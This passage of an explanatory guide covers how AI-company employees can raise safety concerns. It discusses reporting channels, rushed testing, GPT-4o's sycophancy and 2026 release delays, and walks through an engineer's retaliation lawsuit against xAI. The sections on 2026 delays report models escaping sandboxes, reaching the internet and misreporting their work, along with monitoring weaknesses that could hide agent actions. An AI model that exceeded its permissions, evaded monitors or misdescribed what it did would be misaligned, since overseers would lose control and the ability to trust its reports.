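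AIWI's ratings measure only transparency. A company gets the lowest level for acknowledging that it has a whistleblowing policy, the next for publishing the policy in enough detail to assess, and the highest for publishing how the system performs. No company has reached the highest level. AIWI warns that a company can score well with a poor policy, or with published statistics that show widespread retaliation.

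### Where each harm would go

If a tester at OpenAI shows that a model rated High in biology gives usable weapons advice when asked in Welsh, and the company releases the model before anyone fixes the problem, the tester can report an inadequate safeguard and possible noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. The obvious place for Compliance to send the report is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members can compare the finding with a published standard. If someone removed the Welsh results before the group saw them, the tester should also report misconduct.

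At Anthropic, the same tester would use the emergency system if people were already exploiting the fault. If the release broke a commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the tester could report it through the anonymous channel. If the company had kept every commitment but the tester thought them too weak, the tester could raise the concern only in the general forum.

The engineer with the CVs has no threshold to cite at either company. Her concern would go to OpenAI's safety review or Anthropic's general forum, where she would have to persuade someone that the gap matters. If she believes that the model's use breaks anti-discrimination law, she should explain why, because both companies treat legal violations separately. OpenAI could formally investigate a violation by the company or its staff. But if the customer broke the law, OpenAI may decide that there is no misconduct of its own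 to investigate.

A political slant is even harder to fit into these channels. An employee might find a system prompt that tells the model to avoid criticising one party's candidates. OpenAI's category covers biased outputs that could cause harm, so she would have to explain the harm, which is less concrete than a lost job interview. If senior leaders approved the instruction, Compliance could easily conclude that the right people had made the decision. She would have a much stronger case if the sales team had told a federal agency that no such instruction existed, because she could then report possible fraud, which OpenAI classes as misconduct. At Anthropic, the slant would go to the general forum, and the false statement would fall under the unpublished policies.

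The formal channels therefore favour weapons findings, much as the release process does, unless someone has lied about one of the other harms.

### Can the company's own staff judge the company?

The most common criticism is that the people who receive reports work for the company and have a duty to protect it. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's channels in 2025 ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee sued. AIWI notes that the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to avoid internal channels, particularly when company lawyers handle the reports.

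OpenAI has partly addressed this by giving Compliance the central role. It says Compliance tracks each concern, brings in experts and tries to have the right people consider it in time. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all claimed that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. If they can, those powers matter more than the department's name. But OpenAI's policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the head of Compliance, and AIWI could not tell how independent the team is of Legal, human resources and the executives.

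For safety concerns, who the experts are may matter more than whether Compliance is independent. A compliance officer needs expert help to judge a virology answer or a paired-prompt test, and the people who can give it may have worked on the launch. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns a misconduct report, but makes no such promise about the experts who review a safety concern. An employee should ask for a reviewer who had no part in the decision, and suggest a few names.

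Companies have a good reason to want concerns reported internally first. Their staff have the model, the logs and the context, so they can fix a fault much faster than a regulator can. Internal reporting also gives the company a chance to explain anything the reporter has misunderstood.

Reporting internally carries a risk of retaliation. According to AIWI's December 2025 article, 95% of the retaliation cases that the US securities regulator documented involved people who had reported internally. By comparison, AIWI says that only three-quarters of the people who won awards from the regulator's whistleblower programme in 2021 had reported internally first. The two groups are not very comparable, because award winners are a small and successful minority, but if they were, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. Part of the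 difference also arises because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about. The figures therefore support reporting anonymously at least as much as they support avoiding internal channels.

### Nobody publishes the results

No frontier developer regularly publishes how many reports it receives, how many lead to a change or what happens to the people who make them. OpenAI says privacy and legal obligations limit what it tells someone about the outcome of their report. Those are good reasons to keep individual cases confidential, especially at a company where colleagues could guess who was involved, but they don't do much to justify withholding annual totals. About 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published whistleblowing statistics, according to AIWI.

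OpenAI also justifies confidentiality agreements for current and former staff by arguing that revealing its trade secrets could harm national security. This argument is reasonable for model weights or details of a weapons test, but it does not apply to a count of reports or the text of a whistleblowing policy, so the other companies' silence is hard to defend. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. One company, which AIWI declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have the policies published.

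Totals would need careful interpretation. If a company received 40 safety concerns in a year and changed a decision after four of them, it might be ignoring the people who report, or its original decisions might have been sound in the other 36 cases. A low number of reports is ambiguous too. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a low number of reports is not evidence that a company is doing well.

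The most useful figures for an employee would be the share of safety concerns that changed a decision, the typical time to a reply, and the share of named reporters who were still at the company a year later. Anthropic has come closest to providing this kind of information. It has promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows its noncompliance policy, but has not committed to publishing the results. AIWI notes that Anthropic has also informally shared some information on how much people use its reporting channel.

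### Promises that may not bind

Employees may be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. AIWI finds no binding language in the policy that would give them more protection than the law already does, and nothing that tells them the promise may be voluntary. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback" and performance management. OpenAI needs an exception like this, because otherwise poor performers could make themselves impossible to dismiss by filing a report. But a manager could also use the exception to punish an employee for reporting, by giving her a bad review.

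Anthropic says it considers internal reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy legally protected. AIWI was still trying to establish the legal basis for this claim when it wrote about the policy, so an employee should check that basis before relying on the claim.

An unenforceable promise still has some value. Managers learn from it what the company expects, Compliance can apply it as a rule, and breaking it would embarrass the company. But a company that intends to keep its promise could put it in the employment contract. It would spend some money defending weak claims, but it would reassure the employees whose reports it says it wants. Companies have instead tended to resist stronger obligations. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported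 the California law that now requires anonymous channels.

One employee who answered an anonymous survey by AIWI, a whistleblower group, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using the official channels. AIWI also interviewed current and former staff and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. People who talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually distrustful, so these findings are weak evidence about the average employee. But they are the kind of people companies most need to reach with a reporting channel, and a better-worded policy will not help employees who have never read it.

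## When a finding conflicts with the release date

Companies often set a launch date before they finish testing the model. An employee who reports a fault in the last two weeks before launch is therefore asking her managers to give up a fixed date to prevent a harm that is still uncertain. Managers can usually keep the date without rejecting her finding outright. They can leave too little time to test it, rely on a more favourable measurement or give the safety team too few people to pursue it.

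### Testing time shrinks to fit the launch

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, on a date its leaders had set. Members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new test for catastrophic risks, according to three people quoted in a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one source: "We basically failed at the process."

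A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the GPT-4o safety tests, said the tests took one week and that this was enough, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party* reports that a company spokesperson admitted the launch was stressful. The White House said it expected companies to keep their voluntary promises on safety testing, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, but nobody outside OpenAI could make it test for longer.

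The employees complained about the time allowed for testing, not that the model had failed. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that OpenAI can release only models rated "medium" risk or below once safeguards are in place. OpenAI published the card in August, almost three months after the launch, so outsiders could not check the rating at launch. The rule protects people only if testers have time to discover that a model breaks it. The safety review that OpenAI now holds before its own staff use a model should help with this.

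In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new schedule "reckless".

A few days can be enough for automated tests, because a company can run many of them at once. Grading by specialists is harder to speed up. If they can grade 300 answers a week and find none harmful, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after one week, but only about 0.17% after six. Some tests cannot be finished in time at all, such as the laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues, which gave its participants eight weeks.

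Late testing also leaves fewer ways to deal with a fault. Suppose a test takes three days, a specialist needs three more to confirm the result, retraining takes five and the retest takes three, for a total of 14 days. If testing starts ten days before the launch, the company can find the fault but cannot fix it in time, and the employee has to ask for a delay. If she had started a week earlier, she could have asked for a repair. She should work backwards from the launch date and tell the launch lead the last day testing can start and still leave time for a repair.

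### Good numbers outweigh expert unease

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually candid account of how this happened.

Before the launch, the automated tests looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

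OpenAI trusted users' reactions and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the experts' judgment.

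The favourable A/B test results were also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests counted the same ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whatever the quality of its answers. An employee whose finding conflicts with a good score should ask whether the company also used that measure in training.

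User approval is a particularly poor guide to whether a model discriminates, helps people build weapons or gives politically slanted answers. A recruiter may be happy with a shortlist, but the applicants the model marked down never see its answer. Someone who wants to build a weapon will be pleased to get instructions. A user who agrees with an answer's political slant may prefer it to a balanced one.

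After the episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which would include weapons help but not discrimination in how a model scores CVs.

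### Small updates get a lighter review

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. At the time, it published system cards for big launches, and did red-teaming and severe-risk testing only for frontier models and risky new products. The scrutiny a release received therefore depended partly on how important OpenAI thought it was before knowing its effects.

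A developer may update a model many times between major launches. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. OpenAI thinks that several changes that had looked good individually may together have caused the sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update had also launched with a system message, the model's standing instructions, that had unintended effects.

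The engineer with the CVs should therefore repeat her test on the combined model and ask early which reviews the model will go through. OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small, and promised to explain known limitations even for minor updates. If the company launches despite her finding, she can at least ask it to list the gap among the known limitations.

### Too few people to follow up

Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment (research on making models act as people intend), left in 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders over safety. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, he complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This is one departing executive's view, and it does not show how many people or computers his team lacked.

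Two companies' decisions in 2026 are better evidence that staffing limits safety work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If Anthropic needed that many extra people to meet its new standard, its existing safety staff were presumably too few.

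A short-staffed team can neglect a finding without anyone deciding to ignore it. Suppose a team receives five findings a week and can investigate three. After six weeks, 12 are waiting. The team will sensibly start with those that might cross a published threshold, so it may not have reached the CV finding by launch day. The engineer can improve her chances by bringing a finished test instead of a suspicion. A weapons finding will usually get attention sooner, but fewer specialists can investigate it.

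### Who may talk to outside experts

An outside organisation can confirm a finding without worrying about the company's launch date, but the company controls what its researchers may share. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

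Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies.

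OpenAI disputes the three researchers' account. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors.

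The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has good reason to restrict details of a security flaw that could help an attacker, and privacy is a fair reason not to publish the case against a former employee. But privacy wouldn't explain why the company refused to give Korbak himself the details, if it did refuse. Whatever the three did, colleagues who don't know which messages broke the rules will probably share less with outsiders.

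An employee who works with outside testers should ask for written permission that specifies which results she may share, with whom and until when. She should do this well before a launch, when the request is less likely to look like a threat.

### Why a company might release the model anyway

Managers can have good reasons to release a model with a known fault. Every model has faults, including the one customers already use. If the new model is better overall, delaying it until it is perfect exposes customers to the old model's mistakes for longer.

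Suppose the old model handles 5% of conversations with users in crisis badly and the new one 2%. With 100,000 such conversations a week, a two-week delay means 6,000 more bad ones. If the new model is released on time, the group in the CV test would lose about 1,600 interview recommendations over the same two weeks. People can reasonably disagree about which is worse, but the delay clearly does harm too. The engineer should expect this argument and look for an option that avoids both harms, such as keeping only the recruiters on the old model.

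Companies also worry about losing ground to less careful rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but he also calls building it too fast reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, especially if it leads, though he acknowledges that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify this trade-off.

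Even if Amodei is right, his argument doesn't show that a particular two-week delay matters. Mathur reports his estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A two-week delay would use up between 4% and 8% of that lead. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so the same delay could use up a larger share of a lead over a domestic rival, but those rivals may be delaying models too.

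Managers can also say that they learn things from a limited release that they would miss in tests. OpenAI makes this argument about subtle problems such as changes in tone, and it is fair when users notice the harm and the company can reverse it. It is a bad argument for weapons help, because nobody can take back a usable answer. Discrimination falls in between, because the company can restore the old model within days but will not see the difference in treatment in ordinary feedback. A trial release to recruiters would therefore need its own paired-prompt test.

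And the person who objects can be wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. The chance that an update which worries them really is faulty is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

When testers are uneasy about an update, the risk that it is bad more than doubles, but about three times in four it would still be fine. Blocking every launch on this basis would mostly delay good models. The unease is still useful evidence, so a sensible response is to spend a few days finding out what bothers the testers. For GPT-4o, a few days of testing for flattery might have been enough.

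### Sound decision or suppressed warning?

What managers knew and did before the launch is better evidence of whether they suppressed a warning than the outcome is, because reasonable and reckless decisions can both turn out well or badly.

| Evidence | A sound decision to proceed | A suppressed warning |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | The person deciding read the figures and the objection | Someone removed or softened them first |
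| The reasons | Managers wrote them down before the launch | They appeared only after a complaint |
| The standard | Staff set it before the test | Managers relaxed it after seeing the result, without explaining why |
| The plan after release | A named person tracks the fault and knows what result would trigger a rollback | Someone promises to "monitor the situation" |
| The objector | She keeps her role and her access to the data | She loses them soon after objecting, and nobody can show an unrelated reason |

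No single row proves suppression. Managers might relax a standard because the original test was faulty, and an employee might lose access because her project has ended. But if several pieces of evidence point to suppression, the employee has more to report than a disagreement over risk, and at OpenAI she may be able to report the suspected suppression as misconduct.

By this measure, the sycophantic update looks like a misjudgement. OpenAI says the people who decided to release it knew about the testers' unease and weighed it against the other results. However, this is the company's own account, and it does not identify who made the decision.

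The evidence on GPT-4o's original launch is more ambiguous. Planning a party before the tests suggests that leaders expected to launch, but the company could still have cancelled the party. Evidence that leaders refused a specific request for more time, or that someone hid a failed test, would be much more damaging.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, three companies disclosed that they had delayed a release or paused training for safety reasons.

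| Company | What it held back | Main reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use of its most capable models | An agent had got onto the internet during training | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | Shelved |
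| Meta, disclosed in September | Release of a Muse model | Work on safety and security | Several months |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models, and training of the next one | Safeguards needed time to catch up | At least six weeks for the training |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when a model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

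During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found routes to the internet, which OpenAI says it has closed. It found none that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI itself judged when it was safe to resume training. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

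OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case for an employee with a concern. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was acting on concerns from its own researchers. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

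OpenAI had to make a choice, because the model was also better at persisting with difficult work. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the sycophancy episode, although nobody at the company has publicly linked the two.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after its shelved predecessor would have come out. Shelving a model may therefore be a smaller setback than it sounds when the developer already has another version on the way. An employee who asks a company to drop a release should find out when the next one is due.

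Meta gave much less detail. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed Muse by several months, but did not say what its staff had found. He cited the delay as evidence that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because they face liability for harm and users will reject models that do not do what they ask. This argument is more convincing for an agent that disobeys its user than for a model that marks down CVs, because a rejected applicant who does not know the employer used a model can hardly sue over its recommendation.

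Anthropic says no incident or suspected incident led it to postpone its training. Less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that holding back models had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* explains that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. But it had also kept releasing models in the preceding months, and thezvi argues that it only sometimes accepts short-term costs for safety.

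### What the delays had in common

A real incident clearly helped. One preceded each of OpenAI's two training pauses, and an employee who can point to an incident doesn't have to persuade people that the harm could happen, which is the hardest part of her argument. A published threshold seems to have mattered less. One played a part in OpenAI's August pause, but the companies did not cite one for GPT-6.1 Astra or Muse.

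Outside attention probably helped too. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google did so after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due at the White House. In those weeks a delay could improve a company's reputation, and it was less of a competitive disadvantage because some rivals were also slowing down. An employee with the same finding a year earlier might have found it much harder to get a release delayed.

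These are only the delays that companies chose to disclose, and a company has more reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible. Developers may have quietly held back other models, including because of bias.

The five decisions were mostly about security and models acting without permission. None concerned discrimination or political bias, as far as the companies have explained. The misuse that worried Anthropic may have included weapons help, but a clearer example of that concern is the refusal fault that OpenAI fixed in GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

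The closest OpenAI case to political slant is the sycophantic update, since a model that tries to please will tend to echo a user's politics. OpenAI withdrew it only after release, as Google did with Gemini's images of people. For an employee with a bias finding, the promise OpenAI made after the sycophantic update may be more useful than any of the 2026 delays. OpenAI gave hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as examples of behaviour problems, so the engineer can argue that unequal treatment belongs with them. Her measurements strengthen her case, because OpenAI promised to act even on problems it could not measure precisely.

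## Devin Kim's complaint against xAI: one case from first warning to dismissal

Devin Kim alleges that he warned xAI for nine months about discrimination, weapons help and political bias by its Grok chatbot, and that his supervisor fired him for it. OpenAI, by contrast, said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to concerns from its own researchers.

Kim's law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, sets out his account in its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, as case 26CV495445. He is suing xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, mainly for retaliation and wrongful dismissal under California law. The complaint gives only Kim's side, and no court is known to have tested his claims.

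Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The companies and Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who dismissed Kim, do not appear to have answered him publicly since. xAI has changed its name twice and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*.

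### Kim's job at xAI

Kim came to xAI from Scale AI, where he had led a project that helped train AI systems to detect violent or pornographic material. He says that before accepting the job, he asked to speak to Guodong Zhang, a co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, to learn how the company handled risk.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had around 30 employees, and at first reported directly to Elon Musk. He built a platform on which thousands of workers later collected training data. In December 2024, xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Ba.

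The promotion makes it harder for xAI to argue that Kim was generally a poor employee. But xAI had promoted him for building tools, and he did not work on safety full-time until July 2025, so the company could still argue that he was good at building tools but bad at safety work.

### Nine months of warnings

Kim says he made his first complaint in the month of his promotion, after xAI had released an image generator for Grok.

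| Date | Concern | Whom he told | Form | Alleged response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety | Hendrycks and Ba | Unclear | None described |
| January 2025 | Help with bombs and bioweapons | Hendrycks, and Ba at some point | Unclear | Ba dismissed such concerns |
| From June 2025 | Racial and political bias | Keiran Paster, who led a research team, and Ba | Unclear | Paster approved a study of the problem; none described from Ba |
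| July 2025 | Help with bombs and bioweapons | Paster | Discussion | None described |
| July 2025 | Too few guardrails in the coming Grok 4 model | Ba | Unclear | Ba resisted adding them |
| August 2025 | Racial discrimination | The legal department, with a copy to Ba | Written report | None described |
| From August 2025 | Racial discrimination | Zhang, Hendrycks, the safety team and Lily Lim, then head of legal | Mostly presentations | None described |
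| 12 September 2025 | Progress of the safety project | Musk | Meeting | Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models |
| 15 September 2025 | His dismissal that evening | Musk | Written message | No reply |

Kim also attributes some remarks to Ba without linking them to a particular warning. Ba allegedly said "AI safety is useless" and indicated that he was not concerned about Grok helping someone develop anthrax. In autumn 2024, before any of these warnings, he allegedly said "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. If Ba said these things, he had a low opinion of safety work, which makes retaliation more plausible, although he had tolerated Kim's complaints for months.

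The evidence that Kim describes differs a lot between the three harms. His lawyers do not mention any answer in which Grok gave usable advice on weapons. Kim warned that it could, and in July he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training to make the model refuse dangerous questions. Those proposals are reasonable if a company does not know how its model behaves.

Kim had much more evidence on discrimination. In June he and Hendrycks began to study whether Grok treated racial groups differently. Kim says he confirmed over the summer that the latest model did so systematically because of how xAI had first trained it. His lawyers do not name the groups or give the prompts, the number of answers or the size of the difference. They don't need to at this stage, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether the finding would pass the checks that a paired-prompt test needs.

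The study also covered political bias, and Kim says he sought Paster's approval because the topic was sensitive at xAI. The political finding is the vaguest, because his lawyers do not say which side Grok favoured. They describe the August report as one about discrimination.

Kim does not say that xAI changed Grok because of his warnings. He had some support inside the company, since Paster backed the study and xAI let Kim move to the safety team.

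### The channels he used

Kim raised his concerns with his manager, a research leader, the co-founder in charge of model development, xAI's safety adviser, the legal department and Musk. Few employees could take a concern to so many senior people. His lawyers don't mention any report to an anonymous reporting line, a regulator or a journalist before his dismissal.

xAI described its anonymous channel in late 2025, after Kim had left, so he may have worked under different rules. It would probably not have hidden him anyway, since he had already complained to Ba about Grok's biases.

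Sending the August report to the legal department was probably Kim's most useful step, because it left a document that several people received. It's unclear whether any of his earlier warnings were in writing. If they were all spoken, Ba could deny having heard them or remember them as casual remarks.

Kim's most specific allegation of lawbreaking is separate from the warnings for which he says he lost his job. He alleges that around August 2025, Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid safety testing that European Union law required, until Musk intervened. Kim's lawyers do not explain how he knew this or claim that he reported it. The alleged conduct may show what Ba thought of safety rules.

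### Two explanations for "MechaHitler"

On 8 July 2025, during Kim's bias study, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim and xAI both blame instructions the company had given the model, but they disagree about why Grok was following them.

xAI published its explanation three days later, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update unexpectedly brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. They were live for 16 hours. Staff then ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find what had caused the posts, and identified three lines:

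- one told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct"
- another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering
- the last told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging

According to xAI, these lines made Grok echo extremist posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly. Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which this explanation fits less well.

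Kim alleges that the instructions were meant to overcome a supposed bias in the Grok 4 models. His lawyers write that Musk's stated goal was for xAI's models to reject anything Musk perceived as "woke". By their account, xAI should have fixed the underlying bias but instead gave Grok clumsy instructions that pushed it to the other extreme.

Other reporting supports part of Kim's version. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend and told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The new instructions also told it to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, according to Fortune (2025). By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions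 in New York Times tests summarised by The Decoder, although it still leaned left on topics such as abortion. xAI was therefore deliberately changing Grok's politics in the same week as the posts.

That does not prove that the deliberate changes caused the posts. The lines that xAI blamed differ from the ones it had published that weekend, though the first is similar. The Decoder found that after the posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3 but kept a version of it in Grok 4. The company may not have thought the permission was the main cause, or it may have been careless.

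Kim's explanation also doesn't fit the dates well. He blames the posts on an attempt to correct the Grok 4 models. But by his own account, Musk announced the public release of those models on 9 July, the day after the posts, and The Decoder attributes the posts to Grok 3. xAI may have written the instructions for Grok 4 and used them for both models, but Kim's lawyers do not allege this.

The update could have been an accident, as xAI says, and Kim could still be right about the purpose of the instructions. Somebody at xAI once wrote the line about politically correct people, probably to make Grok sound less "woke", and a faulty update could have revived it later.

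The posts are better evidence for Kim's general complaint that xAI's safeguards were weak than for his specific warning about racial bias. He had warned about bias that came from Grok's training, but even by his account the posts came from its instructions, so the retraining he wanted might not have prevented them. Testing the instructions before they went live probably would have. His lawyers therefore overstate the case when they write that the episode "proved Mr. Kim right".

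A less well-known fault in Grok 4 is closer to what he was studying. When users asked the model for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said in order to align itself with the company, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison. Looking up its owner's opinions before giving its own is a political bias, whichever party the owner supports. The model also searched the web when asked for its surname, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. xAI changed the instructions again to address both faults.

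Kim's lawyers also argue that the sexualised images Grok produced in the months after he left prove his foresight. None of the warnings they describe was specifically about such images, though the December 2024 complaint came after the release of the image generator.

### From the meeting with Musk to the dismissal

After the July posts, Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He helped collect data on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons and continued the bias study with Hendrycks.

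On Friday 12 September, he updated Musk on the project. Musk allegedly said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or grading standard, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders the following week.

On Monday evening, Ba came to Kim's desk and took him to an interview room. Kim says Ba told him the safety project was "not working out" and that he and xAI should "go our separate ways". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. A human resources representative took Kim's laptop and escorted him out of the building.

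Later that night, Kim says, Hendrycks told him that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba had kept changing his reason. Kim then wrote to Musk asking to be reinstated. He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

News reports do not all agree on these dates. For example, Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* reports that Kim worked at xAI until October 2025, but his lawyers say xAI dismissed him on 15 September.

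### Did Ba fire him for the warnings?

The timing of the dismissal supports Kim, though less than it first seems to. He had raised concerns every month since June, so a dismissal at almost any point that summer would have come within a few weeks after a warning. It is less likely to be a coincidence that Ba fired him on the next working day after he had briefed Musk, and in the week of the planned demonstration.

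However, Kim's lawyers do not allege that Ba knew what Musk had said about him on Friday, or explain how Ba knew about the demonstration. If Ba knew about neither, the timing could be a coincidence. The lawyers do allege that Ba received the August report, so he knew about the discrimination finding by then.

Either side could cite Ba's remark that the project was "not working out." Ba allegedly gave the safety project as his reason for the dismissal, which would connect it to Kim's safety work. He may have disliked the findings, or he may have thought the research was bad or too slow. But if the research was the only problem, xAI could have returned Kim to the tools that had earned him a promotion.

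A change in the stated reason would be suspicious, because a manager with a genuine reason can usually repeat it. The evidence of a change here is second-hand, since it comes from Kim's account of what Hendrycks told him about a later conversation. In the opening summary, Kim's lawyers write that Ba made and withdrew "a series of false accusations" during the meeting, but their detailed account of the meeting contains only the remark that the project was not working out.

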